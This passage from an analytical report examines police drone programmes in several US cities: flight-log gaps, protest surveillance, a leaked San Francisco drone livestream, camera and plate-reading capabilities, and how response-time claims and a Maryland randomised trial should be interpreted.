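The data in the same presentation are too incomplete to support "overwhelmingly". Of about 1,000 flights between January 2025 and 30 January 2026, 78.7% had no incident type and 93.1% had no incident details, which leaves about 70 flights with a description. Even if all 70 were for minor incidents, the share across all flights could be anywhere from 7% to 100%.

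The blank entries may also differ from the completed ones, because a pilot flying above a parade has no dispatcher's description to copy, as a pilot answering a call does.

The department's own figures confirm the gap, since its five most common incident entries cover only 115 of the 916 flights. Of those 115, 53 were training or other non-operational flights, 51 were responses to dispatched calls (including 19 that also involved watching an event), nine were for event overwatch alone, and two were checks on a barricade. Pilots reported for only 65 flights whether the drone had arrived first.

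The stronger criticism is that the department did not follow its own rules. Its 2024 policy required a quarterly public summary of the type and purpose of drone use, and of whether each use was within the rules and effective. Romero and Whittington found that 94.1% of flights lacked the required summary of activities, and the same share lacked the required supervisor approval. With those records missing, reviewers could hardly judge whether the flights were effective or within the rules.

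The records then became less complete. None of the 187 flights between 30 January and 29 March 2026 had incident details, only two had an incident type, and the records no longer had a supervisor field.

The existing entries include protests, festivals, the Sugar Bowl football game and a second line (a New Orleans street parade with a brass band). These flights may have been within the rules, even though the events were not emergencies. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2024) policy allowed drones to be used for emergencies, tactical operations and "other missions requiring aerial surveillance" within a defined area.

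Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick called the critics "a minority voice" and cited a survey that showed majority support for the department's use of new technology. On the day of the presentation, the department released a dashboard that maps each flight and lists its time, case number and type of use, according to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026). Including the case number is an improvement because residents can use it to look for the matching police report. The city council had just made regular public reporting mandatory.

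### Protest flights in Los Angeles

Los Angeles police began DFR flights in July 2025. According to the department's drone transparency page, the unit does not patrol and sends drones in response to calls from the public or requests from officers on the scene. The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (April 2026) used the department's public flight data to show that the unit had also watched two large protests.

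Police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest against immigration raids on 31 January, and 32 times over the "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration on 28 March. John Wiseman, a software engineer who studies flight data, mapped where the drones had lingered. On 28 March they circled from 2 p.m. until 9 p.m. Nine of the flights began before police ordered the crowd to disperse at 5:30 p.m.

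Each battery lasts 40 minutes at most, so fewer drones were overhead at once than the number of launches suggests. If the average flight lasted half an hour, 32 launches would have kept two or three drones over the protest for all seven hours. That is still near-continuous observation, and it began well before the dispersal order.

The department gave two different explanations for flying drones over protests. Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs told The Intercept that "99 percent of the time" police send drones to a protest because a commander has reported a crime in progress, though sometimes they want to see the size of the crowd. A week later, Detective Michael Hackman told the city's police commissioners that flights over peaceful protests were for "crowd awareness, crowd behavior assessments and crowd size assessments". LAist's *LAPD is using drones more than ever to watch crowds during protests*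 (2026) reports that Hackman linked one of the 28 March flights to a person possibly throwing objects. Jacobs would not discuss individual flights, so outsiders cannot check how many followed a reported crime.

Both officers said police were not recording peaceful protesters. Jacobs said police record only when a crime is occurring, but the department's website says recording starts when a drone reaches "the location or person of interest". The flight data cannot show which practice officers followed. Pilots and officers on the ground can watch the live video whether or not it is being recorded.

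Protests account for a small share of the department's drone flights. Between June and December 2025, the department made 3,030 flights in support of calls and 480 for high-risk operations. It exceeded that combined total in the first four months of 2026, so the 63 protest launches were about 2% of flights in those months. But each protest flight could expose thousands of people engaged in lawful political activity to police observation, so the share of flights understates their importance.

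The Texas state police were more open about their purpose. DroneLife (2025) reports that they recorded the reason for most of their No Kings flights as "Providing Security at a Large Public Event".

### San Diego's 135 operations

The San Diego and Chula Vista police departments are in the same county and had a similar number of drones in 2024, 43 and 36 respectively. But only Chula Vista, El Cajon and Oceanside had DFR programmes when inewsource (2026) surveyed the county in January. The San Diego Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Unit Annual Report FY2026* lists 135 operations between July 2025 and June 2026, up from 110 the year before. Chula Vista flies that many missions in less than three weeks, although one San Diego operation can include several flights.

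Every San Diego entry has a date, a category and a sentence of explanation. About two-thirds of the operations supported SWAT teams, high-risk warrants or searches for suspects, often inside a building. Another 24 provided security for events or dignitaries, including Comic-Con, the Pride parade and a golf tournament. Eight were searches for missing people, seven collected evidence at crime or crash scenes, and one monitored a brush fire.

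Three entries concern demonstrations, and a fourth concerns a funeral after a shooting. On 18 October 2025, police placed a drone on a hotel roof and watched a crowd through its camera without flying it, an operation that an ordinary flight log would not have recorded.

The San Diego list includes no calls about loud music or people blocking a pavement. One likely reason is that a specialist team has to bring the drone to the scene, so officers save it for serious incidents, while a drone waiting on a roof takes little effort to launch. Oakland, another department with relatively few flights, reported 170 drone deployments in 2025, according to Local News Matters. If effort limits flights, departments that add docks should expect to send drones to many more minor calls. A comparison of two neighbouring cities cannot prove this, because San Diego's drone unit also has a different job.

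### Where the logs agree

| Agency | Records | Missing reasons | Flights outside emergency response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chula Vista | Nearly 10,000 flights, 2021–2023 | About 10% had no purpose and no matching call | Investigations |
| New Orleans | About 1,000 flights, January 2025 to January 2026 | 93% had no details | Training, parades, festivals and protests |
| Los Angeles | 63 launches at two protests, 2026 | Police would not discuss individual flights | Crowd monitoring |
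| San Diego | 135 operations, July 2025 to June 2026 | None | 28 events, security details and demonstrations |

Records from all four cities include flights to watch crowds or do other work that was not a response to an emergency call. Axios reported that Chula Vista's drones also broadcast public health messages to homeless encampments early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A mix of serious and minor calls is clear in Chula Vista's records and in the few completed New Orleans entries, but not in San Diego's records. San Diego's police explained every operation, so it is possible to keep a log without missing reasons. Writing 135 explanations a year is much easier than writing several thousand, but a DFR flight usually starts with a dispatch record that software could copy into the log.

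These cities may not be typical. Chula Vista has been flying drones since 2018 under close public scrutiny, and New Orleans has unusually large street festivals. San Francisco has a different mix of missions, with property crime making up 78%, according to *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026). The 196 agencies with public logs are also far fewer than those with federal waivers. They may be more careful than the rest, or they may just have bought a system that included a dashboard.

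### What the camera saw on the way

A flight path records where the drone was, but not where its camera was pointing. WIRED calculated that an average Chula Vista flight crossed 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera, though the camera may not have filmed all of them. Molina described residents who asked why a drone had been over their yard, when the camera had probably been focused on a robbery at the mall. A zoom lens can also film a garden that the drone never flew over.

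Departments have different rules for where the camera points as a drone flies to and from a call. WIRED reported that Chula Vista's operators learned to record from take-off to landing. The department has since set the camera to face the horizon by default on the way back. Oceanside's police point theirs at the sky on the way to a call. Checking whether a pilot followed either rule would require the video or a record of the camera's angle, so a public log is not enough.

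To check Portland's log against police reports, Kaye requested the reports on 10 incidents whose labels, such as "Traffic Stop" and "Behavioral Health", seemed at odds with the programme's stated purposes. She received three in full. In one case, officers had flown a drone through a family's apartment before going in to look for a suspect. In another, they used four drones to find three juveniles who they believed had been in a car that made two turns without signalling and then sped up. Officers detained and identified the juveniles, then released them.

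The public log gave identical coordinates for all four drones, so nobody could tell from it how much of the neighbourhood they had searched. The drones Portland owns can store their full flight paths and the pilot's joystick movements, but the police do not publish those records.

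## What the cameras record: evidence from leaked San Francisco video

Police rarely release video from their drones. Chula Vista, for example, fought a newspaper publisher for four years to withhold 25 routine recordings. In June 2026, two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found live video from five San Francisco police drones on the open internet, where the department had exposed it by accident. Andy Greenberg and Dhruv Mehrotra reported the leak in WIRED on 13 July.

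### A link without a password

San Francisco's police fly Skydio X10s from rooftop docks. Skydio's ReadyLink feature creates a web link that shows live video from one or more drones in an ordinary browser. Bry writes in *No data breach but plenty we can do better* that its most common use is to let officers see a scene before they arrive. The links usually expire after 24 hours, and the person who creates one can require a PIN.

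In December 2025, someone in the department created a link that had no PIN and would not expire for a year. DroneXL (2026) reports that the address later appeared in AlienVault Open Threat Exchange, a public collection of web addresses that security researchers routinely search. Curry and Robert found it there with a standard tool and did not have to bypass any security. Bry wrote only that the link "somehow made it to the open internet".

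Anyone who opened the address could see colour and thermal video, each drone's live location, and the names and email addresses of six police pilots. The researchers reported the address to Skydio about two days after finding it. Skydio alerted the police, and the link stopped working after roughly six months. Without the report, it could have worked until December 2026.

The police said outsiders had "improperly obtained" the link, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SFPD drone livestreams exposed operations online for months, investigation shows* (2026). But the link was a public address with no password. The department also said it had no information that anyone except the researchers had watched. Bry conceded, however, that Skydio's customers had "no insight into who was viewing" such a link, so the police probably wouldn't have known if hundreds of people had watched. Skydio's server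 records might show whether anyone else did.

Skydio first told ABC7 that customers must choose "the right balance between security and accessibility". Within days, Bry wrote that the product had made it "much too easy" to create a long-lived, unprotected link, apologised to the city and promised better controls. Both the department and the company contributed to the leak. The bans on Chinese drones would not have prevented it, since the drones and the software were American.

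### What the researchers saved

Accounts of the archive's size differ because they measure different things. DroneXL says it covers about 48 hours of operations, while Greenberg told KQED's *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026) that the researchers had recorded about 40 hours. He put the total flight time at three hours, so the drones must have been in their docks for most of the recorded time.

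The archive contains 60 videos from 20 flights. Each flight has one video from the colour camera, one from the thermal camera and one from the dock. The accompanying data include more than 5,000 GPS points along 44 miles of flight, with the drone's altitude, speed, heading and battery level. The points are about two seconds apart, and the average flight lasted about nine minutes and covered just over two miles.

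WIRED ran object-detection software on the 20 colour videos and found hundreds of people and vehicles, including 34 people in one frame above a downtown intersection. Dozens of people's faces were clear. WIRED published only a few minutes of video, for privacy and copyright reasons, but gave the flight videos to the ACLU analyst who wrote the group's 2023 report on police drone programmes. The analyst's review is the main independent check on WIRED's description.

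### A chase, a basketball game and a rooftop

The footage includes the kind of chase that police departments cite when they ask for drones. Within an hour, four X10s tracked a suspected car-parts thief across the city until officers tackled him at an apartment complex. A car chase could have endangered other people on the road.

On another flight, a drone followed a car with two men in it. They drove around with no obvious destination and stopped for a minute halfway into a driveway. The drone zoomed in through the open sunroof until the passenger's lap and phone screen were clearly visible. Then the driver parked and took a basketball out of the boot, the two men walked to a court, and the drone flew back.

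The police log gave the purpose as "investigation by plainclothes (Suspicious person in a vehicle)", according to the ACLU. Greenberg, speaking from memory on the radio, linked a flight that ended in a basketball game to a suspected theft from a car. He may have merged two flights. A reported theft would give police a specific reason to follow a car, while "suspicious person" could mean almost anything.

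The ACLU analyst admitted starting to find the men suspicious too, simply because the police were following them. A sharper camera cannot fix this problem, which can have worse consequences than an unnoticed flight. Pho (2026), in *Handshake, not a drug deal?*, reports that a San Francisco defendant spent four days in jail before a case based on drone surveillance collapsed. The defendant's attorney says police mistook a handshake for a drug sale.

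On other flights, drones filmed people who had even less to do with a crime. During a call about an alleged prowler, a drone lingered on a young person wearing headphones on a roof. Another hovered while officers searched an alley where homeless people live. During a well-being check, a drone filmed officers through the windows of a high-rise flat.

Drones also filmed private homes on the way to calls. In some videos the analyst could make out furniture, a Persian carpet and people inside flats, as well as many private roof terraces. Under San Francisco's policy, operators are supposed to keep the camera on what the mission requires and turn it away from places where people reasonably expect privacy. The feeds nevertheless ran from take-off to landing. The leaked videos show what the cameras captured and transmitted, but not how much the department stored.

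The flights also raise doubts about a privacy rule like Chula Vista's, which requires the camera to face the horizon on the way back. Mehrotra said the San Francisco drones usually travelled at 300 to 400 feet, level with the upper floors of a tall building. At that height, a camera facing the horizon points straight at those floors' windows. The rule probably protects privacy better in a low-rise suburb than in a city centre.

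(Those heights are above the 200 feet that the shielded waiver ordinarily allows. The department may have another approval, or the figures may not be heights above the street, which in a hilly city can be very different from heights above the dock.)

Many flights had no visible result. The ACLU analyst describes drones that flew around an area, zoomed in on various things and returned, or hovered over officers who were already there. A few were training flights. Some of the others may have been useful, since finding nothing can save officers a trip, but the video does not include the radio traffic that would show whether it did. The police logs did little to explain the flights. One flight has the category "Criminal Investigation" and the purpose "Check on Well-Being". That could be carelessness, or it could result from the department's rules. The department told ABC7 that it allows drones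 only for active criminal investigations, vehicle pursuits and training, so a pilot on a well-being check would have no category that fits. Bultman (2026), in *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*, found vague and missing entries in the city's flight records more generally.

### Nobody looked up

In more than three hours of video, the ACLU analyst never saw anyone look up or otherwise show that they had noticed a drone. Some people may have heard one and ignored it. Still, the observation supports the ACLU's argument that drones differ from helicopters, which people on the ground can hear and see.

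Police helicopter crews could already film ordinary people in detail, but helicopters were expensive to keep in the air and hard to miss. Drones differ from them more in those respects than in what the camera can see. In an earlier leak, an anonymous source released 1.8 terabytes of Dallas police helicopter video from an unsecured server. According to the Dallas Observer, one sequence zooms in on two men fixing a flat tyre beside a motorway, close enough to read their bumper stickers.

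The ACLU analyst predicts that people will eventually assume police are always watching and will behave less freely outdoors. The leaked video is not evidence for or against that prediction, because the people in it did not know about the camera and so behaved normally.

### How much twenty flights can show

The archive is especially useful because the police did not choose what went into it. San Francisco's police also post drone videos on social media, which Melendez and Myers report they do to demonstrate that the technology works. The leaked flights include the successful chase and the basketball game because both happened while the researchers were recording.

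The archive is still a small sample from one city. The link covered five of the department's 98 drones. By February 2026 the department was making more than 600 flights a month, or about 40 every two days, so the archive probably holds at most half of the flights from the two days it covers. At least four of the recorded flights belong to the same chase, which leaves no more than 17 separate incidents.

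The footage covers too few flights to show how often something happens, though it can show that it does happen. If a drone lingered on an uninvolved person in one of 20 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 0.1% to 25%. Something that never appears in the footage could still happen on more than a tenth of flights.

None of the videos was taken at night, dawn or dusk. This may be the archive's most important gap, since most flights by round-the-clock agencies in Skydio's 2024 study were overnight. The ACLU expects privacy problems to be worse at night, because a lit room is easy to see into from a dark sky. This is right for the colour camera. The thermal camera shows little through windows, since ordinary glass blocks most of the infrared it detects, but outdoors it can pick out a person in an unlit garden.

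### How far the cameras can see

The X10's police camera package has a zoom of about 128 times. Skydio, the manufacturer, says in its *FAQs about X10* that an operator can detect a vehicle at 7.5 miles or a person at 8,200 feet, and read a number plate at about 800 feet. The zoom is "lossless" only up to 16 times in ordinary high definition. Beyond that, the software enlarges the picture without adding detail.

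"Detect" and "read" are very different tasks. The number of pixels that an object covers in the picture is:

pixels across = f × W / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, W is the object's width and Z is its distance. Suppose a plate one foot wide covers 100 pixels at 800 feet. The same lens would then give these results:

| Object | Distance | Pixels across |
|---|---|---|
| Number plate, 1 foot wide | 800 feet | 100 |
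| Number plate, 1 foot wide | 2,000 feet | 40 |
| Person, 1.5 feet wide | 8,200 feet | 15 |
| Car, 6 feet wide | 7.5 miles | 12 |

The 100-pixel figure is an assumption, but the proportions follow from Skydio's distances. At 8,200 feet a person would be about 15 pixels wide, so the operator could tell that someone was there but not who it was. The drone that filmed the phone screen in the leaked video must have been much closer, or its target much larger in the frame.

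The thermal camera's images are coarser, at 640 by 512 pixels, about one thirty-fourth as many as the colour video has at its highest resolution. But the camera can register temperature differences of less than 0.03 degrees Celsius, so a warm body stands out against cool ground even when it covers only a few pixels.

Greenberg said some cars in the leaked video stayed under observation for 10 or 15 minutes. A skilled pilot could keep a moving car in the picture that long by hand, or the X10's click-to-track software could do it. Skydio's feature list also includes "Track in Place" and "Shadow". The leak therefore confirms that drones tracked vehicles for long periods, but the altitude and heading data don't show how much of the tracking was automatic.

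### What happens to the video afterwards

Companies advertise many ways to use drone video and to connect it to other police systems. The evidence that police actually use them varies:

| Function | Best evidence |
|---|---|
| Following one car, or one suspect with several drones | Leaked video |
| Streaming live to any web browser | Leaked link |
| Launching from a gunshot alert | Skydio's account of a working system in Omaha |
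| Launching from an officer's body camera | Tests in Miami Beach, and Skydio's advertising |
| Automatic plate reading from a drone | Flock's statements and one department's plans |
| Plate reading from 2,000 feet | Flock's advertising only |
| Matching faces in drone video | No documented US case found |

Storage is the most ordinary use of the video. The X10 saves video to encrypted memory, and Skydio says its software automatically uploads the files to evidence systems such as Axon's. San Francisco uses Evidence.com mainly because it logs everyone who opens a file, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *DGO 10.12 DPA Rec Grid and SFPD Responses*. Those logs cover only stored recordings, so they could not have detected someone watching the leaked link, which carried live video outside that system. Skydio also offers an uneditable watermark that identifies the drone and the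 time, but only on recorded files.

The San Francisco Police Department's draft order *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026) would require the department to keep video relevant to a case for at least two years and delete the rest within 30 days. City law already sets the 30-day limit, though a captain can extend it for an open criminal investigation.

The city's police oversight agency doubted that a time limit would be enough. An earlier audit had found that police kept files on the 2003 anti-war demonstrations long past a two-year limit. The agency asked for explicit controls on who could see and share drone video, and for guidance on using the zoom. The department refused both requests, replying that the drone programme's manager already controls access and that the drones are "extensions of their own eyes". That is a poor description of a camera with a 128-times zoom.

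The draft also lets the manager share video with "relevant partner agencies". The San Francisco Public Defender argues in *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), a letter opposing the draft, that a 30-day limit has little effect if the recipient can keep a copy for longer. The leak illustrates this, because no police deletion schedule applies to the copies that Curry and Robert made. The ACLU argued more broadly that agencies should collect less data because any collection can leak. To prevent this leak, the department would have had to transmit less video rather than delete it faster, for example by cutting the stream while a drone flew between the dock and the scene.

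### Connecting the drone to everything else

Live video can also go to crime centres, where staff watch it alongside footage from fixed cameras and other data. Skydio lists connections to more than 35 systems, including Axon's Fusus and Motorola's CommandCentral Aware. San Francisco sends its drone video to a Real-Time Investigations Center.

Gunshot detectors, plate readers and emergency calls can also put markers on the drone pilot's map. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, pilots receive live transcripts and AI summaries of emergency calls, and Skydio says a drone is in the air within 10 seconds of a call. In Los Angeles, the software produces more than 9,000 markers a day, which greatly widens the choice of targets, but people still reject nearly all of them. The city's police made roughly 30 drone flights a day in early 2026, or about one for every 300 markers.

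Police can also analyse video after a flight. WIRED's journalists needed only ordinary object-detection software to count the people and cars in every flight. A department could do the same with stored video, for instance to find every white van its drones had filmed in a month. Biometric Update's *Police drone programs raise questions about use of AI, facial recognition* describes such later analysis as a more immediate risk than a drone that identifies people in flight, but gives no example of a department doing it.

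Manufacturers may use the video too. Skydio says customers own their data, but that it keeps some anonymised video to improve its products if the contract allows it, though customers can decline.

### Reading number plates from the air

An automated licence plate reader (LPR) photographs a vehicle and uses software to record its plate, make, colour and distinguishing marks. Most plate readers are fixed beside roads or mounted on patrol cars, but Flock also offers them on its drones. Rahul Sidhu, the company's vice president of aviation, told potential police customers that its drones "are flying LPR cameras as well", EFF reported in 2025.

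Not every Flock drone uses the feature. EFF found that police in Redondo Beach, California, planned to switch it on, and warned that other cities might buy it without realising. Law360's *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* reports that Flock's drones often carry plate readers. This shows that departments have the equipment, but not how many plates it has recorded or how often it is wrong.

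Flock Safety (2025) claims that its Alpha drone can read a plate from 2,000 feet. DroneXL (2026) noted in June that the company's older product pages list 1,000 feet, and that nobody outside Flock had published a test of the new figure. The claim is physically possible, but to put as many pixels on a plate at 2,000 feet as Skydio's camera does at 800, the Alpha would need 2.5 times the angular resolution, a very steady mount, and clear air.

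The standard federal waiver never allows a drone above 400 feet, so the 2,000 feet must also be mostly horizontal. From that height, a plate 2,000 feet from the camera is about 1,960 feet away along the ground. The shallow angle helps, since plates stand almost upright and are unreadable from directly overhead, but another car or a tree can easily block the view.

EFF fears that a drone will record "every car in its flight path". If software needs 100 pixels across a plate to read it, a picture 3,840 pixels wide can cover only about 38 feet, or roughly three traffic lanes, at any distance. If 40 pixels are enough, the picture can cover 96 feet. A drone could therefore log every car on the road it is filming, but it would have to sweep its camera back and forth to read the plates of a whole neighbourhood.

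It is also unclear from Flock's figure whether an officer or software reads the plates. An officer who zooms in on one suspect's plate learns about one car, but software that reads plates throughout a flight adds the movements of many uninvolved drivers to a searchable database, even at a much shorter range than 2,000 feet.

### Facial recognition

There is no documented case of a US police department identifying someone by running drone video through facial recognition. New America's *Can a Police Drone Recognize Your Face?*, an older article, found none, mainly because recognising people from the air was difficult. In 2024, Biometric Update's *US police launch drone programs, but no FRT on UAS* still called the idea speculative.

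Poor image quality no longer reliably protects people filmed by drones from facial recognition. A zoom lens lets a drone film from far to the side, capturing more of the face and less of the top of the head. At a height of 300 feet and a distance of 800 feet, the camera is angled down only about 22 degrees. The leaked video contained dozens of clear faces, although a face that a viewer can see clearly may still be too small or badly lit for reliable matching.

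Some police departments already have both drones and facial recognition. In a 2026 presentation, the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department reported 10,564 drone flights in 2025 and listed facial recognition among the tools of its crime monitoring centre. The slides do not link the drones to facial recognition. San Francisco banned government use of facial recognition in 2019. But according to an opinion article in 48 Hills (2024), the city attorney interpreted Proposition E, a 2024 ballot measure that expanded police use of technology, as allowing police to use facial recognition.

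### Access by federal agencies

The clearest evidence of outside access in San Francisco concerns data from ground-based license plate readers. The city's police gave agencies outside California direct access to their plate reader database, and those agencies marked at least 19 searches as related to immigration enforcement, according to EFF. The Public Defender's letter says the agencies included some in Georgia and Texas.

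San Francisco police data has reached outside agencies in ways that EFF and the ACLU say broke California law, though this is not evidence that federal agents have watched the department's drone video. Plate numbers recorded by a drone could reach outside agencies the same way if a department stores them in a shared database. Live video is even easier to share, since a recipient needs only a web address. Skydio says it gives a customer's data to third parties only with that customer's authorisation and will challenge unlawful demands, but a police department that shares a link has already authorised access.

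## Whether the drones help: police figures and comparison studies

Police departments usually report how quickly their drones arrive, how often the drones arrive before an officer, and how many calls they close without sending anyone. Many of these figures reach the public through companies that sell drones. BRINC's *Policing Smarter From Above* (2026) gives them for Schenectady, New York, and Skydio's *Los Angeles Police Department's DFR pilot program delivers strong results* gives one for Los Angeles. Hoodline's *Minnetonka's Rooftop Drone Squad Now Solves One In Five 911 Calls* (2026) repeats a television station's report on a Minnesota suburb, and the City of Bloomington's *Police drones offer a new view for public safety* describes a two-week trial nearby. CJTTEC gives Brookhaven's figures, and the Las Vegas Metropolitan Police Department presented its own to a state commission.

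Maftah, who reviewed drone policy for Berkeley's police oversight board, gives the share of calls at which Chula Vista's drones arrived first. Police Chief Magazine's *All the Buzz About Drones as First Responders* gives the share of calls handled without an officer for "established" programmes, citing Chula Vista.

| Agency | What the agency counted | Drone arrived first | No officer went |
|---|---|---|---|
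| Chula Vista, California | Total not given | 74% | About 24% |
| Los Angeles | Dispatched calls, total not given | 73% | – |
| Brookhaven, Georgia | Over 1,700 calls in 2024 | 72% | – |
| Las Vegas | Total not given | Nearly 70% | – |
| Minnetonka, Minnesota | 423 calls in six months | About 65% | About 20% |
| Schenectady, New York | 1,529 flights since 2025 | 57% | 33% |
| Bloomington, Minnesota | 396 calls in two weeks | 47% | – |

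Bloomington's share is probably low because it sent its drones to high-risk traffic stops and police dog tracks, where officers are already on the scene. Fairfax County, Virginia, is closer to the larger programmes. Its drones arrived first at more than 70% of scenes, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County police report early success with ‘Drone as First Responder’ program* (2026).

The FAA quotes a police department, apparently Pearland's, as saying its drones resolve about a quarter of 911 calls by themselves and arrive three to six minutes before officers. Drones attend only a small share of calls in most cities, so the department presumably means a quarter of the calls that get a drone.

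### What counts as arriving first

The share of first arrivals depends on how a department counts calls that no officer attends. BRINC writes that Schenectady's drone arrived before every patrol car on 868 of 1,529 flights, the published 57%, and that 497 calls never required a ground unit. The 868 could include those 497 calls or exclude them. Assuming one flight per call, the drone arrived first on 371 of the other 1,032 flights (36%) if they are included, and on 868 of the 1,032 (84%) if they are not.

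The count of calls handled without an officer is also uncertain. Another BRINC page shows the same dashboard on 27 May 2026, with 1,437 flights and 413 dispatches avoided, a rate of 29%. By 9 June the department had made 92 more flights and avoided 84 more dispatches, which would be 91% of the new flights. In the same 13 days the number of arrests that drones had helped with rose by 22, and an arrest needs an officer. The department probably updated old entries or changed what it counts. Either could be legitimate, but the 33% in the table is hard to interpret without knowing which happened.

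### When the clock starts

WTOP's *Drones by the numbers* (2024) reports an average arrival time of just over one minute, based on the police dashboard in Montgomery County, Maryland. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential*, an article about a trial of the same programme, gives a median of 4.6 minutes. The figures probably differ because the dashboard counts from the drone's launch, while the trial counted from the 911 call.

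This difference can make a drone look much faster than it is. NationGraph's *A Police Drone Can Reach a 911 Call in 64 Seconds* compares Montgomery County's 64-second average with a national average of about 7 minutes for patrol cars, which would make the drone more than six times as fast. The trial timed both from the call. Patrol took a median of 12.3 minutes, and the drone was 2.7 times as fast.

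Published comparisons of drone and officer response times in Chula Vista don't fully compare like with like. The Marshall Project compared the city's average drone response of under two minutes with officers' times in other departments, most of which exceeded 20 minutes. Government Technology reported that on Chula Vista's most urgent calls of 2024, drones took about 3.5 minutes and patrol cars nearly 8. This difference of about 4.5 minutes is a better measure of the drones' advantage because it covers one city and one class of call, although the cars presumably also went to urgent calls that no drone attended.

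A department can also report shorter response times by counting a drone's arrival as the response. Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026) reports that a pilot programme in Oceanside halved response times for top-priority calls. If that figure counts drone arrivals, someone who needed first aid may have waited as long as before. San Francisco's police told Mission Local (2026) in June that they had not decided whether drone arrivals would count in their public figures. Matt Dorsey, who represents South of Market on the city's Board of Supervisors, said the drones should not change how police record officers' response times.

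### Drones go to chosen calls

Because staff choose which calls get a drone, its average time describes only calls that suited one.

Limited range alone can keep drones from reaching much of a city. DroneXL (2026) reports that in a trial with two docks in Gilbert, Arizona, drones arrived more than five minutes before patrol officers on 118 calls and avoided the need to send officers in 52 cases. It also reports that the docks, each with a three-mile radius, covered about 4.1% of the town. The 4.1% looks like a misplaced decimal point, since a single circle of that radius covers 28 square miles, or 41% of Gilbert's roughly 69. Even so, large parts of the town could have been out of reach.

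Suppose a city gets 1,000 calls, half of them near a drone dock. Patrol cars take an average of 6 minutes to reach the nearby calls and 10 minutes to reach the others, so their citywide average is 8 minutes. Police send drones to 50 of the nearby calls, and the drones take 3 minutes. The department can truthfully report 3 minutes for drones and 8 for cars, which makes the drones look 5 minutes faster. But cars would have reached those 50 calls in 6 minutes, so the drones were only 3 minutes faster.

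Suppose the pilots also close 10 of the 50 calls without an officer, a rate of 20%. Four of the 10 would have ended without a visit anyway, because the caller rang back to cancel or the noise stopped before a car was free. On another two, the pilot missed something and an officer has to go the next day. The saving is then:

visits saved = 10 closed − 4 that needed no visit − 2 that needed one later = 4

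Four visits are 8% of the drone calls and 0.4% of all the city's calls.

Talking to the caller may also account for some of the calls closed. Drone pilots in Chula Vista and Montgomery County can phone the caller and ask questions before deciding whether anyone needs to go, which a dispatcher could do without a drone. Published closure rates do not separate calls resolved this way from those resolved using the drone's camera.

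To correct for all this, a department would have to track similar calls that got no drone. The St. Paul Police Department (2026) plans to measure how far ahead of patrol its drones arrive, officers' exposure to risk, and clearance rates for certain crimes. These measures are sensible, but only the first is very informative without a comparison group. The Los Angeles Police Department made its drone unit permanent in August 2026, after a 13-month pilot. Its page about the unit says the pilot "achieved its objectives", one of which was to reduce response times, but gives no results.

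### A randomised trial in Maryland

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina and a former Salt Lake City police officer, ran what the university calls the world's first randomised controlled trial of drones as first responders. The first phase took place in Montgomery County from December 2025 to April 2026 and included 652 drone deployments. Pilots listened to 911 calls live and sent drones to high-priority ones, such as reports of burglaries, assaults and missing persons.

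When a drone and a patrol unit both responded, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time. In 19.5% of deployments, or about 127 calls, pilots decided that nobody needed to go in person. The 95% confidence interval for that share is roughly 17% to 23%.

These results agree closely with what police report. The 74% is almost the same as the shares in Chula Vista, Los Angeles and Brookhaven, and it avoids Schenectady's ambiguity because it excludes calls that only a drone attended. The 19.5% matches Minnetonka's figure and is a little below Chula Vista's. Maftah, who recommended that Berkeley reject its police department's drone proposal, also accepts that drones arrive three to five minutes sooner. So there is little dispute that drones usually reach suitable calls before patrol cars do, or that pilots close about a fifth of those calls.

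But the trial's published figures are mostly of the same kind as the police figures. They describe the calls that drones attended. Randomisation is valuable because it allows a different comparison:

effect = average outcome when chance assigns a drone − average outcome when chance withholds one

Two of the trial's findings may rest on a comparison like this. The university reports that drones reduced typical response times and that response times also improved on calls where police did not use drones. It interprets the second finding as relief for overworked patrol officers. Its article does not give the size of either improvement or say whether the trial randomized individual calls, shifts or days.

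The gain a trial measures can depend on whether it randomizes drone use by call or by day. Suppose officers take 12 minutes to reach a call when no drones are in service. With drones flying, they take 9 minutes on calls where a drone helps and 11 on the others, because the drones have freed some officers. If a coin toss decides whether each call gets a drone, the trial compares 9 minutes with 11 and finds a gain of 2 minutes, although the true gain on drone calls is 3. If the toss decides whether drones fly on a given day, the trial can compare drone days with ordinary days and measure both the gain on drone calls and the 1-minute gain on the others.

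Faster response to other calls would be the most valuable finding for a short-staffed department, but the small number of calls involved is reason for some caution. Over five months, 127 calls is less than one a day. If each would have occupied two officers for an hour, the drones saved less than two officer-hours a day. That seems too little to speed up other calls noticeably, unless the savings came at the busiest times or the drones also shortened calls that officers did attend.

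Much of the drone's lead also comes from calls waiting for an officer. Almost half the drones arrived before a dispatcher had assigned one, so a department with more officers free would probably see a smaller lead. This fits Mourtgos's argument in an earlier post, *Staffing Levels are the Most Important Factor Influencing Police Response Times*, which cites research on how police response times affect arrests, solved crimes and injuries. That research doesn't apply directly to drones, because a drone that arrives early can't make an arrest or stop a fight as an officer can.

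The trial also tested an older kind of programme than the federal waivers now allow, because Montgomery County's rooftop pilots had to keep the drones in sight. Mourtgos is among those applying for federal money to study automated launch pods, which could cover more ground. The drones' lead over patrol cars could be smaller on those longer flights, or larger in outlying areas where cars are scarce.

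Mourtgos and colleagues have also completed a study with a large urban police department that measures "time to clearance", the time from officers responding to a call to the end of the incident. This reflects workload better than arrival times do. A drone might let officers leave sooner, but it might also keep them searching longer for someone the camera glimpsed. The study is also meant to cover use of force and whether the benefits justify the cost. The team expected to publish in the summer of 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

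### San Francisco's coin-flip trial

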